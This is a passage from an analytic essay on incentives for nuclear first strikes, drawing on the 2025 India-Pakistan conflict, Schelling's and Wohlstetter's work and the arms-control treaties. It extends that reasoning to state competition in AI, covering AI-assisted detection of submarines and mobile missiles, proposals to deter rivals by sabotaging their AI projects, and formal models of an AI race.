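The argument can be checked against the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, which each had roughly 170 to 180 nuclear warheads. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and bombed nine sites there on 7 May. Pakistan denied any part in the killings and said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. Both sides then used drones and missiles, and on 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases. A ceasefire began later that day.

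Indian officials said that the first strikes were meant both to respond to the last terrorist attack and to pre-empt further ones. India's motives were mainly retaliation and deterrence, but the strikes were also partly preventive, because India wanted to weaken militant groups before they could attack again. This differs from pre-emption in nuclear strategy, since India did not say that Pakistan's armed forces were about to attack and was not trying to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

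Some of the targets were still close to Pakistan's nuclear forces. Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad, is a short distance from the headquarters responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) states that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons, but gives no details. A senior Indian air force officer denied that India had hit the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is widely thought to have stored nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the armed forces had about 30 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead.

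The case is a weak test of the argument because both the threshold argument and Waltz's would predict that neither side would use nuclear weapons. Neither government seems to have expected a nuclear attack, and many of Pakistan's missiles are on mobile launchers that India could not have been confident of finding. The adviser's remark, if accurate, is more informative. A conventional missile aimed near a nuclear headquarters may look just like the start of a disarming strike, and there was far too little time to double-check which it was.

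### Rational leaders and real ones

No state has ever launched a nuclear first strike against another nuclear state, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose nuclear rivals have been through 20 serious crises, each with the same independent risk of a first strike. If that risk was 3 per cent, the chance of getting through all 20 without a first strike was 54 per cent. Even if it was 14 per cent, the chance was about 5 per cent.

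Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in strategists' scenarios but have not been used in war since 1945. He examines American debates about a Soviet first strike and argues that the scenarios, and most criticism of them, leave out how politically difficult it is to decide to use the weapons. Golda Meir's decision in 1973 and the German delay in 1914 support his argument, since both governments put political considerations ahead of military advantage. A rational leader can dislike starting a war or being blamed for one, so these considerations are compatible with the rational argument. But a calculation based only on surviving missiles and expected deaths will tend to overstate the temptation to strike first.

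They also make the argument hard to test. If a leader waits, an analyst can always say that he must have disliked attacking more than the figures suggested. Fearon insisted that a rationalist explanation must be fully worked out before anyone can test it against rivals such as misperception or the habits of military organisations. Testing the threshold argument this way means estimating a leader's values and beliefs from evidence other than the final decision. Kaysen's memo comes close to providing such evidence for 1961, but the evidence for Nasser is mostly what he said after losing the war.

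There is no historical case in which both sides reasoned perfectly. European generals in 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking, Egyptian commanders underestimated the damage a surprise attack would do, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 200 missiles when it had about four. Correcting such errors would not always make war less likely. With better information, Nasser might have struck first. A perfectly informed American president in 1961 would have known that there were only a few Soviet missiles and exactly where they were, so a disarming strike would have looked less risky, but he would also have known that he had little to fear from waiting.

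## Choosing measures that remove the incentive

When a government finds that it or its rival has an incentive to strike first, it can try to change four things: the number of weapons that would survive an attack, the advantage of striking first, the rate of false alarms, and each side's fear of the other. A measure that improves one may worsen another. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, argued that every measure needs careful analysis and that its value depends little on whether it leaves the two sides with more or fewer weapons.

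### Protecting weapons

Protecting a retaliatory force lets more of it survive an attack and so reduces the advantage of striking first. Bombers are also easier to protect than cities, because they can be sheltered underground or kept in the air. Schelling thought that a defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would be little comfort, while one that was sure to save a large part of the bomber force might deter the attack.

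Each method of protection has a weakness. Concrete shelters protect weapons less well as missiles become more accurate, and Schelling expected states would eventually have to hide their weapons or keep them moving instead. Dispersal is expensive, and hiding weapons works only until a rival learns where they are.

He thought submarines were the most promising answer. He accepted that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect them, if only to learn what the Soviet Union might discover, but he hoped no one would find any. He even doubted that Americans should want to be the only ones with safe submarines. If the United States did not intend to strike first, it would benefit from the Soviets being confident of that, since a Soviet leader who feared losing his missiles might fire them early. But submarines can also leave the other side with fewer surviving bombers, because they can approach its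 coast and fire at bomber bases with almost no warning.

Weapons that would not survive an attack are the easiest to give up, because their owner loses little power to retaliate. The United States removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in April 1963, as Kennedy had secretly promised during the Cuban crisis, and a Polaris submarine in the Mediterranean took over their role.

A state can also protect its weapons by getting its rival to accept limits on counterforce. Schelling suggested keeping each side's missiles far from the other's, since accuracy fell with distance, and banning tests of large weapons, so that nobody could be confident of destroying an underground silo. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 came close to the first idea. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the American Pershing II in West Germany,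 which Soviet leaders feared could reach their command centres within minutes. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

Such limits are hard to design. Most weapons can serve for either a first or a second strike, and Schelling warned that a ban on everything that could threaten a missile might leave too little to retaliate with. A ban on accurate guidance might also remove technology that mobile missiles turn out to need.

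### Giving up surprise

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted on the blog Isegoria, Schelling wrote that a state can keep its retaliatory force safe from surprise attack either by ensuring the force can survive one or by preventing the surprise. He had already shown, in a footnote to his surprise-attack paper, that a state can gain by making its own surprise attack less likely to succeed.

Suppose that an attack by either side achieves surprise with probability Q, and that a war without surprise is worth 0, as before. A side that waits gets peace with probability 1 − P. If its rival attacks, it loses h only when the attack comes as a surprise. Waiting is therefore worth

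(1 − P) − PQh

A side that attacks gains h only if its rival was waiting and the surprise works, so attacking is worth

(1 − P)Qh = Qh − PQh

The term −PQh appears in both and cancels, which gives the condition for waiting used earlier:

P < 1 − Qh

With h at 0.9, the attack threshold is 10 per cent if surprise is certain to work, but 55 per cent if it works half the time.

When the two sides have different chances of achieving surprise, the same comparison gives each side a threshold of

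(1 − Q(own)h) / (1 − Q(own)h + Q(rival)h)

A state can therefore raise its rival's threshold by reducing its own chance of surprise, even if the rival does nothing in return. The table shows the effect when h is 0.9.

| Chance of achieving surprise | This side's threshold | Rival's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both 100% | 10% | 10% |
| This side 50%, rival 100% | 38% | 18% |
| Both 50% | 55% | 55% |

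Suppose one side has a 15 per cent basic chance of attacking by mistake, its rival has a 5 per cent chance, and surprise is certain. The rival attacks because the 15 per cent risk it faces is above its threshold of 10 per cent. The first side can foresee this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the first side cuts its own chance of surprise to 50 per cent, the rival's threshold rises to 18 per cent, which is above the risk it faces. Both sides now wait, and the situation is worth about 0.83 to the first side.

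Schelling compared this to two business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business until both have one. By the same logic, a rich state might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, or choose patrol routes that protect its own bombers without bringing them closer to their targets.

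The rival must be able to see the change, because a state that gives up a capacity in secret reassures nobody. The measure also will not restrain a rival that prefers launching a surprise attack to peace.

### Watching each other

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. He meant this "open skies" proposal to reduce both the chance of surprise attack and the fear of it. The Soviet Union refused. In its 1958 reply to Gromyko's complaint about bomber flights, the United States also said that the Soviets would accept open skies if they were really worried about surprise attack.

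Wohlstetter called that argument absurd. Photographs could reveal an attack that needed long and visible preparation, but the United States kept its bombers ready because a modern attack might need no such preparation. No camera could "disclose an intention from 40,000 feet", whether the crew was in a missile bunker or flying a bomber on what might be a training flight. He thought aerial photography could help check a list of bases, and that some inspection agreements might make a large surprise attack less likely. But a country that relied on open skies alone could lose its power to retaliate.

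Schelling agreed that inspection would not work by itself, and suggested combining it with rules that kept bombers and missiles where inspectors could watch them. Such rules conflict with concealment. When hurricane winds once disabled a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force, it mattered a great deal whether the Soviet Union knew only that such damage was possible or knew that day that the bombers could not fly.

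He saw more promise in inspection that lets an innocent state prove its innocence. A state planning a surprise attack will hide the evidence, but two states close to war by mistake both want the truth known. He proposed keeping more inspectors, aircraft and communications in place than an ordinary treaty needed, so that in a crisis each side could quickly show the other that its forces were standing down. This would reduce fear and make false alarms less dangerous, but a bluffing government could use it to gain time.

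Shared warning could help before a crisis too. Schelling suggested that each country let the other build observation posts on its soil, which could make alarms earlier and more reliable. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging data on missile launches, but it never began operating. Schelling also warned that the use of such equipment can change. A satellite that reassures a defender by watching for an attack one year may help an attacker find targets the next.

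Information can slow an arms race as well. If each side feels safe as long as its rival has less than twice as many missiles, both can stop building once they know how many the other has. A side that has to guess will build against the highest plausible figure. Schelling noted in 1960 that the Soviet Union might gain by correcting an exaggerated American estimate, if it could do so without revealing where its missiles were. The American belief in a missile gap rested on such an estimate. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union that August and helped to correct it without Soviet consent.

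### Cities, defences and low ceilings

Traditional disarmament plans tried to abolish the most terrible weapons first, protect civilians, and reduce the number of weapons as far as possible. Schelling's reasoning can support the opposite of each aim.

Schelling regarded weapons that threaten only cities as defensive, and compared a stable balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages, in which each ruler handed over members of his family as security for a promise. He extended this argument to the strategist Bernard Brodie's suggestion that deterrence might call for "super-dirty bombs", whose fallout would make even a few surviving weapons horrifying. Fallout acts slowly, so it is much more useful for punishing an enemy than for disarming one.

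City defences weaken this threat, and Kent's calculations showed that they can give the greatest help to the side that strikes first. Disputes over them also blocked arms reductions. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet arms negotiator, blames missile defence for the failure of two summits in the 1980s, when Washington wanted to test defences in space and Moscow wanted to confine the research to laboratories.

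Wohlstetter was less willing to leave cities undefended. If a war began by accident, he wrote, defences and counterattacks might raise the number of American survivors from 50 million to 120 million. In a country of about 175 million people, that would cut deaths from 125 million to 55 million. On those figures, defences would reduce the expected number of American deaths unless they more than doubled the chance of war. Schelling's objection is therefore strong only if defences greatly increase the incentive to attack.

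Low ceilings on missile numbers are risky because a small force is easier to reduce to almost nothing, as Schelling's missile duel illustrated. They also give a state that cheats a larger advantage. Suppose two states agree to have 200 single-warhead missiles each, every missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and one state secretly builds another 200. An attack with all 400 would leave its rival with 50 missiles, instead of the 100 that would survive an attack with 200. With a ceiling of 800, the same 200 hidden missiles would reduce the survivors only from 400 to 350.

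Wohlstetter similarly doubted that anyone could monitor an agreement well enough if the permitted force was small and vulnerable, and he thought the complete abolition of nuclear weapons would be hardest to police. But the low ceiling is dangerous because the missiles are vulnerable. If all 200 were on submarines that nobody could find, missiles hidden from inspectors would make no difference.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, disputes Schelling's view that a disarmed world would be unstable. It argues that powers willing to give up their nuclear weapons would also have set up much stronger enforcement than the UN Security Council now provides, with a swift conventional response to any violation. They would then have less to gain by rebuilding their arsenals in a crisis, and less to fear if a rival did. This argument is plausible once abolition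 has succeeded, but less reassuring for the years just before, when each state would have only a few weapons and nobody would have tested the enforcement.

### Fewer warheads, and the end of the treaties

Putting fewer warheads on each missile makes a first strike use up more of the attacker's force. In the earlier example of two states with 200 three-warhead missiles each, an attack with 134 missiles left the victim with 150 warheads and the attacker with 198. If each state instead put its 600 warheads on 600 missiles in separate silos, the attacker would have to fire all 600 to destroy half of the victim's missiles. The victim would then have 300 warheads and the attacker none.

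Building 400 more missiles and silos would be expensive. It would be cheaper to keep the 200 missiles and remove two warheads from each. As in the earlier one-warhead case, an attack would then leave the victim with 100 warheads and the attacker with none. This option reduces the advantage of striking first without increasing the number of surviving warheads.

Washington and Moscow formally adopted this reasoning on 1 June 1990, when George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the aims of future arms talks. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990) records a commitment to remove "incentives for a nuclear first strike", reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles and bombers, and give priority to highly survivable systems. The two governments also agreed to discuss the relationship between offensive weapons and defences, and to exchange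 information each year on planned changes to their forces.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, followed in July 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. According to PNND, a network of legislators who support disarmament, the Soviet Union also agreed to eliminate 22 launchers for its heavy SS-18 missiles a year for seven years. That would halve the number of launchers to 154, each for a missile with ten warheads.

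START II, which Bush and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, went much further. It would have banned every land-based intercontinental missile with more than one warhead, eliminated the SS-18, and cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads. Submarine missiles could still carry several warheads because they were hard to attack in a first strike.

START II never came into force. Russia had most of its warheads on the missiles that the treaty would ban, while the United States had a large share of its own on submarines. To match the Americans, Russia would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles, which it could hardly afford at the time. Schelling had foreseen this kind of difficulty in 1960, when he observed that a narrow agreement is more likely to favour one side than a broad package whose biases cancel out.

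The US Senate approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament approved it only in 2000, on condition that the United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited missile defences. The United States left that treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. By 2014 the United States had nevertheless reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, while Russia kept building missiles with several warheads.

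New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each but did not limit how many a missile could carry. It expired on 5 February 2026. The podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. At the end of September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

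On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". As Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, the leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and did not commit to cutting their arsenals. China has long resisted formal talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two.

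As of late 2026, no treaty limits how many strategic weapons the three largest nuclear powers may have, how many warheads they may put on a missile, or how extensively they may defend their cities. Broader agreements, such as the 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, do not cap their arsenals.

Restraint is still possible without a treaty. Schelling pointed out in 1960 that the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped nuclear tests without a formal agreement, each apparently expecting the other to resume if it did. He thought such arrangements needed simple rules, because "no tests" is easier to recognise than a limit on their size. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, which shows how quickly such restraint can end. A rule of one warhead per land-based missile would be just as simple, but satellites can count silos much more easily than the warheads inside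 them, so without inspectors each side would have to trust what the other said about its warheads.

### What stability costs

Making retaliatory forces safer may make smaller wars more likely. If neither side can disarm the other, answering a local attack with all-out nuclear war would be suicidal, so an aggressor may not believe a threat to do it. Schelling took this objection seriously, but replied that limited retaliation would become more credible because a state could carry it out with less fear of provoking an all-out attack. Wohlstetter preferred stronger conventional forces, partly because he thought any war between major powers greatly increased the danger of a general one.

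Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many more crises occur and how much safer each becomes. Suppose, with invented figures, that vulnerable forces lead to five serious crises, each with a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, for a combined risk of about 10 per cent. If protected forces lead to 20 crises with a risk of 0.2 per cent each, the combined risk falls to about 4 per cent. More people might still die in conventional wars, mainly in the countries where the great powers fought.

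Protecting forces is also expensive. Schelling complained that officials still talked as if disarmament could only save money, even though a force that could wait out a crisis might need more spending on shelters and communications. A rival might mistake the higher budget for preparations to attack, so a stabilising programme could increase fear unless its purpose was clear. He advised governments to explain that purpose openly at home, since the enemy would also be listening.

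The moral objection is that the resulting peace depends on a standing threat to kill millions of civilians who have no say in it. Schelling did not deny this. He called stable deterrence "a poor second best" to a peaceful disarmed world, and asked whether people who could manage complete disarmament could also learn to live with weapons without using them. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects disarmament to be easy, but it doesn't make the threat more acceptable.

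Weapons designed to survive an attack and destroy cities don't help if deterrence fails by accident, because they might then destroy cities in a war that nobody wanted. Schelling urged both governments to prepare ways of stopping such a war before they had used all their weapons. Each would need to spare the other's cities at first, because the threat to destroy them with its remaining weapons would be almost all it had to bargain with. Both sides would also need leaders who were still alive and able to talk to each other, which is a reason for neither to target the other's command.

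## Applying the test to states competing in AI

A lead in artificial intelligence could give states a reason to strike first in two ways. It could expose a rival's nuclear weapons to attack, which would bring back the danger Wohlstetter described. Or the AI project could be likely to give the leading state so much power that a rival would rather destroy the project's data centres than let it succeed.

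Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the podcast 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that a large AI lead could undo deterrence from the mid-2030s. They largely agree that an attacker would need to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons at about the same time, then stop the rest by blocking the order to fire them or shooting them down.

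### Submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies listen for submarines, but the latest ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that measure a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and from radar satellites that may be able to detect a submarine's slight wake on the surface. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and a defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads.

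Pimpale thinks large numbers of cheap satellites would change this. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Pimpale suggests adding satellites that measure depth with pulses of light, which in clear weather could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. He accepts that satellites would provide only occasional sightings, and that following a submarine continuously would require underwater drones. AI could help those drones steer themselves, but better software alone may not fix two other limits that Winter-Levy points out: most of them have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances.

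Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which an attacker could find more easily with AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software that searched this material could greatly shrink the area in which a launcher might be hiding, and the attacker could then bombard that area with nuclear warheads. Lalwani expects defenders to respond with decoys, netting over roads and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Radar satellites would work at night and through cloud, but they would still have to distinguish a launcher from a decoy.

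An attacker with a very good chance of destroying each weapon may still be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a state has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all 110 is only about 33 per cent. In the earlier bargaining example, an attacker needed a better than 92 per cent chance of preventing any retaliation. To reach that threshold here, it would need a success rate of about 99.92 per cent against each target.

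The results would not be independent, however, if the whole attack relied on one new method of detection. A method that found one submarine would probably find others of the same class, so the chance of complete success could be well above 33 per cent. The chance of a disastrous failure would also rise, and nobody could rehearse the attack to find out which to expect. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

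### Missile defence and command

Missile defence could intercept weapons that the first strike missed, but for now it costs far more than the missiles it has to stop. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale expects AI to reverse the cost ratio by taking over most of the design, testing and paperwork that make aerospace products expensive. If an interceptor cost $100,000, he writes, it would make sense to build more of them.

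His own figures suggest that this would be hard to achieve. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research, development and administration account for about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. Eliminating those expenses entirely would reduce costs by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and materials. Pimpale thinks component prices could fall a lot too. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may be worth only a few thousand.

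Decoys make the defender's problem harder still. Suppose a missile and 20 decoys, at $10,000 per decoy, cost $1.2 million in total. A defence that cannot tell the decoys from the warhead has to fire 21 interceptors, which would cost $2.1 million even at $100,000 each. If AI could pick out the warhead, one interceptor might be enough. Recognising decoys therefore matters much more than making interceptors cheaper, and rivals have a strong reason to hide or falsify the test data that the software would learn from. They could also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a harbour.

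Command networks are the most uncertain part of the assessment. The American network includes more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that a direct nuclear hit might not destroy. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible danger, mainly because it could delay retaliation while other weapons reached their targets. Pimpale also thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system, but might use flaws found by AI to confuse or slow it. A submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, so even a short delay could be decisive.

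The attacker would not know whether its software worked, because testing it on the real network could look like the start of a war. Orders may also remain in force after the people who gave them are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Perimeter system had a similar purpose.

### How large a lead, and for how long

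The two forecasts differ mainly over whether the threatened state could keep up. Winter-Levy compares how quickly one state can turn AI progress into a military advantage with how quickly its rivals can adapt. If rivals adapt more slowly, their forces will be vulnerable at times. He and Lalwani expect this vulnerability to be rare and incomplete, because the defender can use cheap countermeasures that require no advanced AI. Pimpale imagines a lead so large that the attacker can overcome each countermeasure for less than the defender spent on it. New silos would then protect the weaker side only until its rival had built the weapons to destroy them.

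Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case if the lead is short, because a state needs years to put up thousands of satellites and interceptors, and its rivals can watch it doing so. Pimpale's case is more convincing if the lead lasts long enough to finish building them and the other side cannot copy or steal the technology. But if AI only helped a state interpret data it already collected, its rival might see no change and have no reason to respond.

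Much of the debate is about a "splendid" first strike, which would leave the victim with no nuclear weapons, but a country can have an incentive to strike first well before it is able to do that. Suppose it would lose 20 cities if its rival struck first. Ellsberg's critical risk would be 50 per cent if AI reduced its losses from striking first to 10 cities, and 10 per cent if AI reduced them to two. Winter-Levy says that most academic specialists see little point in destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. This is Waltz's argument, and it is less reassuring when leaders believe that war is coming.

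States might also act on a danger that doesn't exist. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Pimpale expects states that fear losing their deterrent to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, long before anyone has finished the systems they fear.

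### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear powers. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies and finally to missile strikes on data centres. To make this safer, they recommended that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections.

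The motive for such an attack is preventive. A rival may expect the finished AI system to give its owner overwhelming power, even though the unfinished project poses no immediate threat of attack. The rival is then in the same position as Fearon's declining state, which fights now because it cannot trust a stronger opponent to treat it well later.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is partly misleading, because MAIM works only as long as each side can destroy the other's AI project, whereas nuclear deterrence is most stable when neither side can destroy the other's forces. Burying or dispersing data centres would therefore weaken MAIM, although protecting nuclear forces in the same ways makes a nuclear balance safer. An attack on a data centre would also leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact, so the attacker could not hope to escape retaliation by striking first.

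Whether sabotage would be worth that risk depends on four quantities. Let q be the probability that the rival's project would otherwise lead to its domination, s the probability that sabotage would stop it, r the probability that sabotage would start a war, and W how bad that war would be compared with domination. Sabotage is worthwhile if

qs > rW

Suppose sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war twice as bad as domination. A state should attack only if it thinks the project is more than 40 per cent likely to lead to domination. If spare data centres and hidden copies of the software reduce the chance of success to 20 per cent, sabotage is not worthwhile however dangerous the project seems. Sabotage may also only delay the project, in which case the state might have to attack again. Five attacks that each carried a 10 per cent risk of war would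 carry a combined risk of about 41 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that this danger undermines the case for racing. Americans who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk a limited attack to stop it. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals expected to win the race themselves. The first contradicts the assumption that governments understand the advantage. A project of this size would be very hard to hide, and if rivals had good reason to expect to win, the United States might well lose.

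The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but it does not show that they are true. Fearon rejects the first in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that a state without advanced AI could still destroy some of an attacker's cities with missiles or smuggled bombs, so it would remain very dangerous to invade. If he is right, coming second in AI would not be a disaster that justified war. Secure nuclear forces would then also give rivals less reason to attack data centres.

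Critics of MAIM have mostly questioned whether its threat could work. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the proposal has no clear red line that a rival could monitor and that the threat to attack may not be credible. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that a victim might not know who had sabotaged its project and might be unable to retaliate. MAIM also depends on watching a rival's progress, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledged. A state that misjudged how close its rival was to superintelligence could easily attack a harmless project or wait too long.

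Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. That could change if AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

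Replying to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival's lead became insurmountable, so the sensible course is to turn the impulse to sabotage into stable deterrence. This is a reasonable answer to people who think states would do nothing. But a threat deters only if the other side knows which actions would trigger it, and an AI project may have no single step as easy to recognise as the arrival of missiles in Cuba.

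### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

Instead of sabotaging a rival's project, a state can try to finish first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a model in which the risk of a global catastrophe does not discourage this. The model is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people.

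Tan begins with a nuclear standoff. A state that strikes first pays a cost I. With probability π it disarms its rival and gains a prize worth V, and otherwise it suffers damage D. Waiting is safe and is worth 0. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

More destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. If I is 10 and π is 0.5, the prize has to be worth more than 120 when D is 100, and more than 1,020 when D is 1,000.

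In the AI race, I is the cost of deploying the system and π is the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe that costs both states D. Suppose for now that the loser of the race gets nothing. Deploying first is then worth

πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the rival deploy first is worth

−(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both expressions and cancels, so a state does better to deploy first whenever V is greater than I/π. With the same numbers, this threshold is 20 for any D. The last two columns of the table show the value of each choice when the prize is 60.

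| Damage D | Prize that justifies a nuclear strike | Prize that justifies deploying first | Value of deploying first | Value of letting the rival deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 20 | −30 | −50 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 20 | −480 | −500 |

Both states would be better off if neither deployed, yet each prefers deploying first to letting the other do so. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 120 when D is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when D is 1,000. A greater danger therefore widens the range in which rational states race towards an expected loss. For the same reason, Tan doubts that the warning from a smaller AI disaster would stop the race.

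Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, but the difference comes from what the model assumes about waiting. In his nuclear standoff, a state that waits is safe. Schelling's starting point was that it may not be. If the rival might attack anyway with probability P, and that attack would also cost D, the threshold for striking becomes

(I + (1 − π − P)D) / π

With D at 100, a 50 per cent risk of attack reduces the threshold from 120 to 20, exactly as in the race.

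The race, in turn, resembles a safe standoff if the rival may hold back. If P is now the probability that the rival will deploy when this side waits, and peace without deployment is worth 0, the threshold for deploying first is

(I + (1 − P)(1 − π)D) / π

It is 20 if the rival is certain to deploy, 70 if the rival is equally likely to deploy or wait, and 120 if the rival is certain to wait. The catastrophe cancels out completely only when each state is sure that the other will deploy.

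Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own engineers more than the other's. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. If D is 100, the prize needed to justify deploying first falls from 20 to zero, because the state believes it is protecting the world from a more dangerous system.

### What the loser keeps

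Tan thinks the loser's share of the prize would be close to zero, but his formulas allow for a larger one. If the loser receives a share S and the winner keeps the rest, the threshold for deploying first rises to

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

| Loser's share of the prize | Prize that justifies deploying first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 25% | 40 |
| 40% | 100 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough |

The loser's share would have to be large to remove most of the pressure. With D at 100, the loser would need about 45 per cent for states to wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together.

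Even without an agreement, a loser might gain something by buying or copying the winner's technology. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Nuclear weapons would also limit what the winner could demand. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but can still do little to make it give way on matters it cares about. This is a good reason to doubt that the loser would be helpless, but a state could be safe from invasion and still receive far less than 40 per cent of the benefits of AGI.

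Defeat could also be worse than getting nothing. If the winner's system is safe but the winner uses it to conquer the loser, giving the loser a payoff of −20, the threshold for deploying first falls from 20 to zero. A state would then deploy a system worth nothing to it just to prevent its rival from winning. Secure nuclear forces help most in this case because they make conquest much less likely.

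Tan recommends a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the gains, but this faces Fearon's commitment problem, since a winner powerful enough to dominate its rival would have little reason to share them. Tan also proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice what each side would lose in the catastrophe to correct the incentive fully, which he admits is impossible, though a smaller one would still help. Governments may have more success limiting their own losses from defeat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare for a rival's AI-enabled weapons and avoid strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes.

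### When restraint is stable

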